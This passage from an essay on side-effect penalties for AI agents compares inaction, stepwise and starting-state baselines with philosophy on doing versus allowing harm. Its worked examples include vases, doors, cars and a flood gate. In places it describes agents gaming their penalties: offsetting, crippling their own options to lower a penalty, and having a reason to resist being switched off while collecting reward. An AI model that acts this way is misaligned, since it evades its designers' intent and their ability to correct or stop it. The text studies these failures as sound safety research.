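| Inaction, decrease-only measure | $\beta$ | 0 | 1 |
| Inaction, absolute measure | $\beta$ | 0 | $\beta + 1$ |

(The stepwise version needs an inaction rollout to give these figures.)

The owner loses the same vase in both cases, but with either inaction baseline the penalty is $\beta$ if the robot knocks it off and 0 if the robot fails to catch it. Raising $\beta$ doesn't help, because even at $\beta = 1000$ the robot would take up to 999 extra steps to avoid knocking the vase off but wouldn't take one to catch it.

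Few moral philosophers would defend such a sharp difference. Foot ranked positive rights below negative ones but still gave them weight, so on her view a failure to catch the vase should count for between 0 and $\beta$. The claim that doing harm is worse than allowing it is therefore not enough to justify the figure of 0. If the two are equally bad, even a small gap between the figures has no moral basis.

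### Smith, Jones and the bathtub

The best-known argument that letting harm happen is as bad as causing it comes from *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (Rachels, 1975). In 1973 the American Medical Association had condemned mercy killing while allowing doctors to stop extraordinary treatment of dying patients. Rachels thought this policy relied on a distinction between killing and letting die that had no moral importance of its own, and he tested the distinction with two cases.

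Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies. He sneaks in while the child is in the bath, drowns him, and makes it look like an accident. Jones would gain in the same way and sneaks in with the same plan. But as Jones enters, the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones is ready to push the child's head back under, but he doesn't need to, and he watches the child drown.

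The argument has three premises:

1. The cases are exactly alike, except that Smith kills the child and Jones lets him die.
2. Jones behaved no better than Smith.
3. If the difference between killing and letting die mattered morally in itself, Jones would have behaved better than Smith.

It follows that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. The first premise supports the third, because any other difference between the cases might hide the effect of this one. To support the second, Rachels points out that the men had the same motive and aim, and imagines Jones pleading that he only let the child die. If letting die were less bad in itself, this defence would have some weight, and Rachels thinks it has none.

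Rachels also explains why people think killing is worse than letting die. Most killings we hear about are murders, while most cases of letting die we hear about involve doctors with humane motives. We learn to think worse of killing because of the bad motives that usually accompany it. Rachels (1979), in *Killing and Starving to Death*, uses the name "Equivalence Thesis" for the view that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

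An inaction baseline would give Smith a penalty of $\beta$ and Jones a penalty of 0. Jones's readiness to cause the harm himself doesn't change his penalty, because the penalty depends on effects and he never had to act.

The same argument applies to the vases. The robot, the vase and the effort needed to save it are the same in both cases. The vase's owner would find little comfort in learning that the robot had only watched it break. If we accept that neither robot behaved better, and that any morally important difference between causing harm and allowing it would show up here, then the gap between $\beta$ and 0 doesn't reflect anything morally important in itself.

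### Whether the cases are alike

Scott Hill rejected the first premise in 2018, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Jones could either kill his cousin or let him die, but Smith could not merely let his cousin die, because the child was in no danger until Smith arrived. To give the killer the same options as Jones, Hill imagines a man who finds his cousin already drowning and kills him rather than letting him drown. This seems worse than what either Smith or Jones did, and Hill argues that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

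The objection applies to the vases too, since the robot in the first case had no falling vase to ignore. In a corrected first case, the robot would catch a falling vase and then smash it. The stepwise baseline penalizes the smashing but the initial inaction baseline does not, as with the vase put back on the conveyor belt.

One reply to Hill is that the man's determination to do the killing himself shows a worse character, and that we mistake this for a worse act. Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, answers that anyone who says this must explain why the determination is worse if killing is no worse than letting die. He adds that Rachels's argument is open to the same charge of confusing character with conduct. Smith and Jones have the same character, which may lead us to judge their acts as equal when they are not.

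The robot that catches a vase and smashes it has no character that could confuse our judgment. It is a strange machine, but the owner loses one vase either way, and does not obviously have more to complain about than if the robot had stood still. To that extent, the vase cases support Hill less than the bathtub case does.

### Malice

A different worry is about the second premise. Both men want a child dead for money, which may be so bad that we overlook a real difference between their acts. Similarly, the unreachability measure gives the same figure for one broken vase as for a hundred.

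Quinn explained how Smith and Jones could be equally to blame even if killing is harder to justify than letting die. People have a weaker right to keep the police out of their homes than to keep other citizens out, because more reasons can override it. Yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by another citizen. Quinn concluded that blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how easily a right can be overridden. Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so we can't use their cases to learn which act would be harder to justify.

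Frances Kamm suggested another way to bring out a hidden difference, by imagining that killing the man responsible would bring the child back to life. She thinks this would be permissible if the man were Smith but not if he were Jones. If she is right, the two cases are not morally equal, even if they seem so at first.

Rachels answered the point about malice by arguing that a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for those reasons. But in the cases Rachels has in mind, death is no worse for the patient than going on living. These cases remove the harm along with the malice, so they do not show that doing and allowing harm are equivalent.

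Hill compares two cases in which a child dies but you act without malice. In the first, you press buttons over four years to spend $3,400 on things such as video games, fancy beer, dental work and books for your children, when you could have used the money to save a child's life. In the second, you get the same goods in exchange for pressing buttons that cause a child to die. Hill finds the first permissible and the second not. A defender of the Equivalence Thesis can reply that we are too lenient about the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the distinction between doing and allowing harm does not matter, there should be an outcry over our failure to prevent the deaths of millions of children from causes such as malnutrition and measles. Both sides can therefore explain Hill's pair, but the defender of equivalence has to give up a judgment that most people live by.

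The vase breaks in both robot cases, and the robot bears no malice in either, so they are a cleaner test than the bathtub cases in this respect. We can also use them to test justification, as Quinn's point requires. Suppose five vases are falling, and the robot can save them only by smashing a sixth. With the starting-state baseline, standing by incurs a penalty of $5\beta$ and smashing the sixth incurs $\beta$, so the robot smashes it as long as the effort reduces its reward by less than $4\beta$. With an inaction baseline and a decrease-only measure, standing by incurs no penalty and smashing the sixth incurs $\beta$, so the robot lets all five fall. This is the choice Foot wanted from the judge who could save five people by framing one.

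Letting five vases break rather than breaking a sixth is a foolish choice if all six belong to the same person. It looks much better if the sixth belongs to a neighbour who has not agreed to lose it, for Quinn's reason that the neighbour should have a say over what happens to their own things. But neither baseline records who owns the vases. The inaction baseline rightly protects the neighbour's vase, but it also protects the sixth vase when a single owner would gladly give it up to keep the other five.

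### Whether a factor must always count the same

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, attacks the third premise. Rachels infers that if killing is no worse than letting die in the bathtub cases, it is no worse in itself in any case. This assumes that a factor that matters at all makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. The assumption would hold if the moral status of an act were a sum to which killing always added the same negative amount. But Kagan asks why the factors should be added rather than, say, multiplied.

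In the simplest case, the inaction penalty multiplies three numbers: $\beta$, the size of the loss, and a factor that is 1 if the loss would not have happened by default and 0 if it would. Suppose a designer tests this penalty with a cup that can't break. The penalty is 0 whether the robot knocks the cup off the shelf or lets it fall, because the size of the loss is 0 in both cases. If the cup could break, the penalty would depend on what caused the fall, but this test can't show that.

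Kagan also points out that the method can support contradictory conclusions. Someone could describe a pair as well matched as Smith and Jones in which the killing seems far worse, as Hill later tried to do. By the same reasoning, that pair would prove that killing is worse in itself. If the two pairs really are equally well matched, the reasoning must be invalid.

Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, thinks the mistake lies in a naive version of addition. Let $v(X)$ be the value of a fact $X$. The naive rule is that the value of two facts together is the sum of their separate values:

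$$v(X \cap Y) = v(X) + v(Y).$$

If we take $Y$ to be the same fact as $X$, the rule gives $v(X) = 2v(X)$, so every fact has a value of zero. The trouble is that the rule counts whatever $X$ and $Y$ have in common twice. Brown's corrected rule counts it once:

$$v(X \cap Y) = v(X) + v(\overline{X} \cup Y),$$

where $\overline{X} \cup Y$ means that either $X$ is false or $Y$ is true. This rule is compatible with Kant's view that happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. The effect of one factor can therefore depend on the others even though values still add up. Brown rescues additivity from Kagan's criticism, but the rescued version no longer supports Rachels's inference.

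A more helpful reply for Rachels is to claim less. *Killing, letting die and the bare difference argument* (1996) defends the argument as showing only that there is no intrinsic moral difference, meaning one that depends solely on the distinction between an act and an omission. If killing is worse than letting die only when some other factor is present, the difference doesn't depend solely on that distinction. One good pair of cases is enough to refute the claim that killing is always worse when everything else is equal.

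This reply works for the narrow claim, but Rachels wanted to apply the result from the bathtub case to hospital cases, where the other factors are different. Kagan's objection still rules out that inference, and it would equally rule out an inference from the bathtub case to robots. Finding out whether the distinction matters for machines therefore requires considering cases about machines.

### What the argument would show about a machine

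Rachels judges Smith and Jones by their motives and by the excuses they could give. An agent in a gridworld has no excuses to give, so the second premise must instead be that a design that lets the vase fall is no better than one that knocks it over. Samuel Scheffler's defence of the distinction between doing and allowing harm is also harder to apply. He argued that we need some such distinction to treat one another as responsible agents, and probably no one treats a tidying robot that way.

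Other defences apply partly to robots. Fiona Woollard argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that our bodies and belongings are truly ours only if others may not harm them and we may sometimes decline to use them to prevent harm. Victims need the first protection from a robot as much as from a person. The second protects whoever would have to help, and a robot has no evident claim to its own time or body, although its owner may object if it leaves its work to catch every falling vase in the street. So even if Rachels is wrong about people, a machine may have less freedom than a person to let harm happen, which makes a penalty of 0 for letting the vase fall harder to defend.

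Whether a designer should build the distinction between doing and allowing harm into an agent is a further question. The essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim* separates intrinsic justifications of the distinction from pragmatic ones, and Rachels's three premises concern only the intrinsic kind. To conclude that a designer has no reason to treat doing and allowing differently, we need at least two more premises: that the distinction has no practical use, and that the agent can tell which losses people want it to prevent.

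The second of these fails for the measures considered so far. Suppose a designer tries to follow Foot and gives a harm that the agent allows a fraction $\lambda$ of the full penalty, by mixing the two kinds of baseline:

$$\beta\big[(1-\lambda)\, d(\text{actual};\, \text{inaction}) + \lambda\, d(\text{actual};\, \text{start})\big].$$

With a decrease-only measure, the penalty for knocking the vase off is still $\beta$, and the penalty for letting it fall is now $\lambda\beta$. The robot takes the extra step to catch the vase whenever $\lambda\beta$ is above 1. But if the measure counts an eaten dish of sushi as a loss of the same size, the robot will take one extra step to snatch someone's meal under the same condition, so no value of $\lambda$ makes it catch the vase but leave the meal alone.

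A designer who agrees with Rachels can still keep the inaction baseline, because the Equivalence Thesis is about the agent's conduct as a whole, and the penalty only partly determines that conduct. The designer could add a reward for preventing a collision, equal in size to the penalty for causing one. The agent would then sound the horn for the human driver and leave the sushi alone. But somebody has to decide to reward the agent for preventing collisions but not meals, which is the kind of human input that Vika said impact measures try to avoid.

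## The open door and the red light: dangers the agent has itself created

If a robot watches two other drivers collide, its designers could argue that the crash is not part of its impact, because the robot did nothing to cause it. That argument is much weaker when the agent created the danger and can still remove it. In 2020 Krakovna published two examples of this, one about a door and one about a car. Both cause problems for the stepwise inaction baseline, which had handled the vase on the conveyor belt well.

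### The door

In the version by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent starts inside a house and must open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind blows in and knocks over a vase. The agent can prevent this by closing the door before it walks on.

Suppose reaching the shop earns 10 points, closing the door loses 0.5, and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 4. The deviation depends only on the vase, and is 1 if the vase ends up broken in one world and whole in the other.

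The initial inaction baseline, applied once at the end, compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start. In that case, the agent would still be indoors, with the door shut and the vase whole. An agent that closes the door therefore scores 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, and an agent that leaves it open scores 10 − 4 = 6.

The stepwise baseline needs inaction rollouts here, because the vase is still standing when the agent opens the door. The penalty then builds up action by action:

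1. The agent opens the door. If it did nothing from then on, the wind would break the vase. If it had done nothing instead of opening the door, the vase would have stayed whole. The agent loses 4 points.
2. Suppose it now walks off and leaves the door open. The vase will break, but it would also break if the agent stood still at this step, because the door is already open. The agent loses nothing more.
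3. Suppose it closes the door instead. The vase will stay whole, whereas doing nothing would have let it break. A decrease-only measure ignores this gain, but an absolute measure takes another 4 points.

| Penalty | Closes the door | Leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 10 |
| Initial inaction | 9.5 | 6 |
| Stepwise inaction, decrease-only | 5.5 | 6 |
| Stepwise inaction, absolute | 1.5 | 6 |

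Without a penalty, the agent leaves the door open to save half a point. The decrease-only stepwise penalty takes 4 points from both plans, so the agent still leaves the door open to save that half point. The absolute measure widens the gap between the plans to 4.5 points, which gives the agent a stronger reason to leave the door open than it has with no penalty.

Under the stepwise baseline, leaving the door open beats closing it at every penalty weight $\beta$, and once $\beta$ is above 10 the agent stays at home because neither trip is worth the penalty. Under initial inaction, the agent closes the door whenever $\beta$ is above 0.5 and still gets its shopping done.

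The agent loses the 4 points in the first step because a breakage is predicted. If it then closes the door, the prediction turns out false, but the agent doesn't get the points back. Researchers wanted the stepwise baseline to work this way. In the discussion of the Alignment Forum post *overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, a commenter welcomed the stepwise comparison because it avoids penalizing the same action repeatedly, which could help prevent offsetting. The drawback is that the agent receives the full penalty as soon as it creates a danger, and from then on the danger is part of the default.

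### The red light

In Krakovna's other example, the agent has to drive along a straight road and earns a reward at the far end. After it accelerates once, the car keeps a constant speed, so doing nothing means driving on. A pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. To avoid hitting the pedestrian, the agent has to stop and then accelerate again.

With the stepwise baseline, the inaction rollout predicts the collision as soon as the agent accelerates, so the agent incurs the penalty at that point. Once the car is moving, running the light is the default, so it adds nothing to the penalty, while stopping probably would. The initial inaction baseline instead compares outcomes with a world where the car is still parked and the pedestrian is unhurt, which gives the agent a reason to brake.

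Counting a death far more heavily than a vase in the deviation measure would not make the agent brake. Suppose a death counts as a hundred vases, which makes the penalty 400 points. If the trip is worth less than that, the agent never sets off. If the trip is worth more, the agent sets off and drives through the light, because it loses the 400 points whether or not it brakes.

The car is the morally clearer example. A human driver who sees a pedestrian ahead and doesn't brake has killed someone, even if the driver's last movement came a hundred metres earlier. On Foot's account, the driver started the sequence that ends in the death. The door is less clear, since the wind causes the damage and the agent only removed a barrier, which Foot would call enabling. But the agent that opened the door still seems to have more reason to close it than a passer-by does.

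### A man who left his own fire burning

English criminal law treats people who create a danger differently from passers-by. The leading case concerns a man named Miller, who was squatting in an empty house in Birmingham. In a police statement quoted by Lord Diplock, one of the judges, Miller said he had lain down on his mattress, lit a cigarette and fallen asleep. He woke to find the mattress on fire but "hadn't got anything to put the fire out with", so he went into the next room and went back to sleep.

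Miller's defence against the charge of arson was that he never combined a guilty act with a guilty state of mind, as a crime normally requires. He was asleep when he set the mattress alight, and once he was awake he did nothing. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, rejected this defence in March 1983 (ICLR, *Regina Respondent and Miller Appellant*, 1983). In *Regina v Miller*, Lord Diplock saw "no rational ground" for sparing people who fail to counteract "a danger that one has oneself created" when they have the power to do so and the state of mind that the offence requires.

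English law imposes no general duty to rescue, so a stranger who had looked in at the window and walked on would generally have committed no crime. The principle in Miller's case also applies beyond fires. In 2003 the High Court considered the case of a man who had not told a police officer about a hypodermic needle in his pocket, and she injured herself on it while searching him.

Once Miller woke up, a stepwise baseline would treat him like the stranger at the window. The baseline also has a weakness that the door and car examples don't show, because its penalty for creating a danger depends on a prediction made at the time. Someone lighting a cigarette doesn't usually expect to fall asleep holding it. If the agent's model fails to predict the fire, the agent gets no penalty for starting it or for leaving it to burn, even if the house burns down. Under initial inaction, an agent that discovers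 its own fire has a reason to put it out, whether or not it foresaw the fire.

### Letting oneself do harm

Miller did what Jason Hanna calls letting oneself do harm. In Hanna's example, which Unruh discusses in *Letting Climate Change*, someone puts lethal poison in a teapot one morning. The victim drinks from that pot every afternoon and will die unless the poisoner gives a warning now. Keeping quiet ensures that the morning's act becomes a killing, though the silence is not itself a killing.

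Ingmar Persson presented such cases as a paradox for anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it. The poisoner's silence seems permissible because it only allows a death, and impermissible because the poisoner will have killed someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* calls this way of putting the objection unfortunate, but two variants of the case make the difficulty plain:

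- The poisoner has time either to warn the victim or to save two strangers from drowning in a pond. Most people think the poisoner ought to warn the victim, so keeping quiet seems worse than ordinary allowing.
- Two people are about to drink the tea, and the poisoner can reach them in time only by running over a stranger who is trapped on the road. Most people think this would be wrong, so keeping quiet seems less bad than killing.

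We can apply an impact penalty to the same choices. Suppose each death adds $\beta$ to the penalty, the measure is decrease-only, and the poison is already in the pot.

| Baseline | Warn one victim or save two strangers | Run over one stranger to save two victims |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Saves the strangers | Runs over the stranger |
| Initial inaction | Warns the victim | Runs over the stranger |
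| Stepwise inaction | Has no reason to do either | Does not run over the stranger |

Under the initial inaction baseline, the two strangers would have drowned anyway, so only the death of the person run over counts against the agent. But the deaths of the two people the agent poisoned would also count, each as much as any other death, so the baseline favors running someone over to save them, which adds one death and prevents two. The stepwise baseline rules out running over the stranger, but it also doesn't penalize the agent for letting the people it poisoned die. Most people would say that the agent should save the people it poisoned, but not by running someone over, and neither baseline gives both answers.

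Unruh concludes that letting oneself do harm is a non-standard way of allowing harm. An ordinary bystander is connected to the death only by failing to prevent it now. The poisoner also acted earlier, and what the poisoner does now determines whether that earlier act was a killing.

That describes the difference but doesn't explain why it should matter. Persson suspected a kind of moral self-indulgence, in which people care more about not doing wrong themselves than about how many others die. Unruh answers that people who expose others to a risk wrong them, and so owe them more than they owe strangers. This duty puts the victim ahead of the people in the pond, but it doesn't justify killing someone who is on the road in order to save the victim.

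Hanna had considered and rejected this answer because it seems to leave out harm that someone has yet to cause. In his example, a man will become violent in his sleep unless he buys an expensive drug, but the money would prevent more harm if he gave it away. It seems he should buy the drug, though he hasn't wronged anyone yet. Unruh replies that we can also owe something to people we will foreseeably wrong, just as someone who tends to drive drunk ought to book a cab before going out.

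The duty doesn't depend on blame either. Suppose the poisoner used arsenic unknowingly because one of the victims had labelled the jar as sugar. Unruh thinks the poisoner should still save the tea drinkers before helping strangers. This matters for robots, which are poor candidates for blame. We can think the vase's owner has a claim to have the door shut without deciding whether a robot can feel responsible.

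An agent that clears up only the dangers it has created is also more practical for a designer, because it needs less guidance than one that should prevent every loss. For example, the designer doesn't have to tell it to let a diner eat sushi, since the agent didn't put the sushi at risk.

The designer could try to build Unruh's middle position directly by keeping the stepwise penalty and adding a fraction $\lambda$ of the initial inaction penalty at the end, both decrease-only. With $\lambda = 0.2$, leaving the door open scores 10 − 4 − 0.8 = 5.2, so the agent closes it for 5.5. It warns its own victim before helping strangers, because the victim's death adds a penalty of $0.2\beta$ and theirs add none. The penalty is $1.2\beta$ for running over the stranger and $0.4\beta$ for letting two victims drink, so the agent stays off the road. With seven victims, the penalty for letting them drink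 rises to $1.4\beta$, and the agent runs the stranger over. People would disagree about whether that is acceptable, but they disagree about human cases in the same way.

### Does it have to be the same vase?

When the agent opens a door and endangers a vase, closing the door protects that same vase. Suppose the agent instead leaves the door open and catches a neighbour's vase that was about to fall off a shelf. The first vase breaks, whereas the neighbour's would have broken if the agent had stayed at home. A measure that only counts broken vases shows no deviation, because the agent has offset the loss of one person's vase by saving another's.

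Relative reachability does better here. Each vase can be whole or broken, which makes four combinations. Having the first vase whole and the second broken is still possible in the baseline world but not in the actual one, so the agent loses one combination in four and the deviation is 0.25. Krakovna and colleagues criticize empowerment, a measure of an agent's control over its surroundings, on similar grounds, because it can stay the same when one reachable state replaces another. An agent could put a vase where the sushi was on the belt, let it break, and lose no empowerment.

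People who buy carbon offsets face a similar question, which is whether protecting one person can make up for endangering another.

### Proposed repairs

Krakovna and colleagues say that undoing an effect, or offsetting, is desirable unless the effect is part of the task. An agent that opens the door to go shopping should therefore close it again, but an agent whose task is to save the vase from the belt should not put it back. The initial inaction baseline encourages offsetting in both cases, and the stepwise baseline removes it in both.

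Their repair, which kept the vase off the belt, is to use initial inaction and reward the agent in every state where the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues objected that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may outweigh the penalty for other damage. In the door example, suppose the agent earns $r$ points for every step it spends at the shop, and closing the door delays it by one step. Closing the door then loses the agent $0.5 + r$ points but avoids a penalty of 4, so with any $r$ above 3.5 the agent leaves the door open and lets the vase break.

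Two examples illustrate their other two objections. A taxi that collects fares all day has no finished state to reward, and our shopper would have a reason to resist being switched off while it stood in the shop earning points.

Krakovna also suggested a hybrid for tasks where rewards are rare, in which the baseline assumes the agent has done nothing since its last reward, rather than since the start. When the agent takes the vase off the belt and collects its 50 points, the saved vase becomes part of the new baseline, so putting it back counts as damage. The shopper gets no reward until it reaches the shop. Until then, the baseline still has the door shut and the vase whole, so the agent closes the door. If the wind is slow and the vase is still standing when the reward arrives, the designer needs to run a rollout at that moment to catch the breakage. Otherwise the new baseline will include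 the breakage, and the agent won't be penalized for it.

After each reward, the hybrid has the same problem as the stepwise baseline. A shopper that couldn't close the door on the way out, perhaps because its hands were full, has no reason to go back and close it once it has received the reward. If the taxi receives a reward at every step, the baseline resets at every step, so the hybrid becomes the stepwise baseline.

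The new baseline that Lindner and colleagues sketched uses a causal graph to protect whatever follows from reaching the goal, while leaving the agent free to undo everything else, but they had no version for tasks without a goal state. Later proposals have mostly moved the trade-off around:

- Naiff and Goel see merit in a compromise where the agent plans a fixed number of steps at once and the designer compares the result with inaction over that window. If the window covers both opening and closing the door, the agent closes it. It has little reason to reverse changes from long ago, but it also has no reason to remove an old danger, and harm that arrives after the window closes goes unnoticed.
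- Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, penalize each change in the distance from the baseline, and they prove that the total depends only on the agent's final impact. If an open door counts as a vase about to break, and we ignore discounting, the agent loses 4 points for opening it and gets them back for closing it, so it scores 9.5. With initial inaction and an absolute measure, however, the agent at the conveyor belt gets its 3 points back for returning the vase, and scores 50 for that instead of 47 for keeping it safe.
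- *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) imagines an agent that learns its true objective only after a delay, and shows that it should stay able to complete a wide range of objectives in the meantime. Such an agent would close the door in case somebody turns out to want the vase. By that standard alone, though, it has just as much reason to save a vase from a draught or to take a diner's sushi.

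### Paying to restrict its own choices

The inaction rollout causes part of the problem with the door. It assumes that the agent never acts again after opening the door, so it leaves out any plan to close it. Lindner and colleagues compare this to judging a jump without letting the jumper plan the landing. They suggest that the rollout after the agent's action could instead follow the agent's own policy, while the baseline rollout still assumes inaction.

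With a decrease-only measure, an agent that is going to close the door would then lose nothing for opening it and would score 9.5. But once the agent is outside, the vase breaks in the baseline whatever the agent does. Closing the door would now lower its score by 0.5 without avoiding any penalty, so the agent leaves the door open. If the rollout predicts this, the agent loses 4 points when it opens the door and scores 6. Before opening the door, it would therefore give up as much as 3.5 points for a device that forces it to close the door afterwards.

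An agent is time-inconsistent if it would give up reward to limit its own later choices. A restriction that makes the agent shut the door would be welcome, but Stuart Armstrong found a case where the restriction benefits nobody. A robot on a grid earns 1 point for stepping on a blue button eight steps away. Its penalty uses attainable utility with the stepwise baseline, and the only other goal included is stepping on a red button. The robot never intends to step on the red button, but it incurs a penalty for each step that makes the button easier or harder to reach.

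Suppose a reward $n$ steps away is worth $0.95^n$ and $\beta$ is 1. The direct route to the blue button takes the robot from seven steps away from the red button to three and then back to seven. It scores

$$0.95^8 - 2(0.95^3 - 0.95^7) \approx 0.345.$$

Now let the robot disable its own ability to move south for the next 14 turns, which puts the red button at least 15 steps away. It incurs one penalty for the lost ability. After that, nothing it does on the way to the blue button changes how soon it could reach the red one, and it scores

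$$0.95^8 - (0.95^7 - 0.95^{15}) \approx 0.428.$$

So the robot would give up as much as 0.083 points to cripple itself for a while. (With a decrease-only measure, these numbers favour the direct route, 0.504 to 0.428, but a route that kept approaching and leaving the red button could bring the incentive back.)

People sometimes have reasons to limit their own future choices, and Unruh considers one such case. An agent has put five people in danger. She can press a button that saves them and kills someone else, and later a second button that would reverse this. Unruh thinks that if the agent ought to reverse her decision, she shouldn't disable the second button in advance, but if she ought not to reverse it, she does no wrong by disabling the button. Armstrong's robot gives up its ability to go to the red button only because the penalty depends on what it could have done. It would never have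 gone there anyway, so it isn't protecting itself from a bad decision.

In a follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong asked whether the agent's incentive to limit its own actions came from the stepwise baseline, which resets at every turn. He found that the incentive arises because the penalty depends on the best the agent could do with the actions available to it, and that it can arise under the other baselines too. Switching to the initial inaction baseline would make the agent close the door but would not remove this incentive. A penalty based only on the state of the world, such as whether the vase is whole, gives the agent no reason to limit its actions.

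Armstrong was only partly satisfied with that answer. A designer can describe a robot that can't go south as having fewer actions, or as being in a new state where "go south" has the same effect as standing still. Under the second description, the robot is formally time-consistent but still cripples itself. A commenter suggested having something outside the robot calculate the penalty as if the robot could still go south. The robot would then gain nothing by disabling itself, unless it could get the outside calculation to treat its options as changed.

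## The flood gate and the winding road: when doing nothing withdraws protection

In the red-light example the road was straight, so the car would stay on it if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues also considered a winding road, where an unsteered car soon crashes, so the stepwise inaction baseline always contains a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it gets no penalty, because the crash would have spilled the coffee too.

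The agent could also scrape the car along a wall, or drive it into a ditch on purpose, and a decrease-only measure would still give a penalty of zero. An absolute measure is worse because it penalizes the agent for preventing the crash. Suppose a wrecked car adds 1 to the deviation, spilled coffee adds 0.1, $\beta$ is 10, and the designer compares the two worlds one step later. An agent that takes the bend with a full cup differs from the baseline by 1.1 and loses 11 points. It loses 10 if it takes the bend but tips out the coffee, and nothing if it crashes.

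Inaction rollouts don't help, because a car that has just taken one bend crashes at the next if the agent then does nothing. The predicted futures with and without the first turn both end in a crash, a few seconds apart.

The initial inaction baseline works if the car is parked when the agent starts, because the coffee then stays in the cup. But Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving. In the baseline, the car then leaves the road at the first bend and remains a wreck for the rest of the trip, so the agent can damage anything inside the car during that time without penalty.

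Lindner and colleagues see this as a problem for any task that requires continuous control. A cleaning robot can safely do nothing, but a machine that has to make constant corrections can't. They think a baseline should represent a safe policy, one that harms neither the surroundings nor the system itself. Krakovna and her co-authors had argued in 2020 that a baseline doesn't need to be safe, giving the example of a car that stays in its garage while other drivers crash. Their argument is weaker on the winding road, where the agent's own car causes the damage.

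### The flood gate

The problem becomes more serious when an agent takes over protecting other people. Suppose a keeper holds a flood gate shut by leaning on a lever. At six in the evening, with the river high, a robot takes the lever and the keeper goes home. If nobody leans on the lever, the gate opens and the river floods the town. By morning the water will have fallen and the danger will be over.

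The robot earns 10 points for holding the gate all night. It could then earn 12 points for another job, but it would have to leave the gate. A flood adds 1 to the deviation, $\beta$ is 100, and the penalty depends only on whether the town ends up flooded.

| Baseline | Holds the gate | Lets go |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 10 | 12 − 100 = −88 |
| Never deployed | 10 | 12 − 100 = −88 |
| Initial or stepwise inaction, decrease-only | 10 | 12 |
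| Initial or stepwise inaction, absolute | 10 − 100 = −90 | 12 |

Under the stepwise baseline, letting go is the no-op, so the actual and baseline states are identical. The deviation is therefore zero under any measure, however large $\beta$ is. The initial inaction baseline also includes the flood, because the gate would have opened at six o'clock. With either baseline, the robot lets the town flood for 2 extra points, and an absolute measure even penalizes it for keeping the town dry.

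The keeper went home because the robot was there, so the town floods if the robot does nothing. If the robot had never been deployed, the keeper would have stayed at the lever and the town would not have flooded. The choice between these two baselines therefore matters here, although Lindner and colleagues call them only slightly different.

The designer could give the robot more than 12 points for holding the gate. The robot would then stay until it could do a job with a higher reward, so the town's safety would still depend on the rewards for other jobs.

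### When the robot's run begins

Now suppose the designer switches the robot on an hour earlier, at five o'clock, while the keeper is still at the lever. If the robot did nothing from then on, the keeper would never leave. The town is therefore dry in the initial inaction baseline, and letting go scores −88 instead of 12. The robot does the same thing in both versions, so the scores differ only because of when the designer switched it on.

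With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the robot incurs the penalty of 100 when it takes the lever, because the keeper then leaves and the robot does nothing in the rollout. If the measure is decrease-only, taking over and holding the gate all night scores −90, taking over and then leaving scores −88, and refusing the lever scores 0. The robot therefore refuses, even if it would have held the gate more reliably than the keeper.

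The never-deployed baseline doesn't depend on the clock in this way, but the designer has to work out what people would have done without the robot. That is easy enough for one night. After ten years, the town might have hired more keepers or built a wall. If the town bought the robot because it could no longer find a keeper, the flood is in this baseline as well and the robot can let go without penalty. (A second machine that was ready to take the lever would complicate the comparison further.)

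### Stopping one's own help

Does letting go of the lever do harm or allow it? Jeff McMahan discusses similar cases in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He thinks that, in general, someone who removes life-saving protection lets the victim die if they provided it themselves, but kills the victim if someone else provided it.

In one of McMahan's cases, a swimmer is hauling a drowning man to shore when the man panics and starts to drag him under. The swimmer pushes him off and swims away. McMahan thinks the swimmer lets the man die, even though the push is an action, because the swimmer has only stopped rescuing him. In another case, a woman has agreed to stay connected to a sick violinist who needs her kidneys to live. When the violinist's enemy creeps into the hospital and disconnects them, the enemy kills the violinist rather than letting him die.

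McMahan adds that the protection must still be in progress. Suppose a worker seals a cracked pipe at a factory and removes the seal years later, and the escaping chemicals kill someone. The worker supplied the seal, but it no longer needed anything from him, so he killed the victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a third factor from McMahan's earlier work, which is whether the aid has begun to take effect. If someone learns that their accountant is about to give a tenth of their income to a starving village and phones to stop the payment, that person only allows the villagers to die.

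We can apply these conditions to the old story of the boy with his finger in the dike. The boy supplies the protection himself and has to go on supplying it. If he gets tired and goes home, he lets the townspeople drown. If he instead fills the hole with cement and later comes back and chips it out, he kills them.

The stepwise baseline gives matching results for a robot in the boy's place, provided the robot goes limp when it does nothing. The robot incurs no penalty for letting its finger drop out of the hole, but it incurs the full penalty for chipping out the cement, because the cement would have stayed if the robot had done nothing. The designer doesn't have to specify which protection is finished, because protection is finished if it lasts when the agent does nothing. An initial inaction baseline that begins before the repair doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the dike bursts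 in that baseline either way.

### The respirator

The match fails when stopping help requires an action. In an example by Samuel Rickless, a doctor has put a patient on a respirator when five more arrive who will die without it. The doctor unplugs the first patient to save the five. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this seems a clear case of merely allowing harm, and McMahan's account appears to classify it that way. Bronner's *Two Ways to Kill a Patient* (2018) uses the name "Standard View" for the claim that doctors who withdraw life-sustaining treatment allow a patient to die.

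Suppose a hospital robot has connected one patient to a respirator, and unplugging that patient would save five others. Under the stepwise baseline, doing nothing leaves the respirator running, so unplugging it incurs a penalty of $\beta$. A decrease-only measure doesn't count the five lives saved, so the robot lets the five die. Under the initial inaction baseline, if the run began before the robot connected the first patient, all six would have died by default. The robot can then unplug the first patient without penalty, which is closer to what most people would accept.

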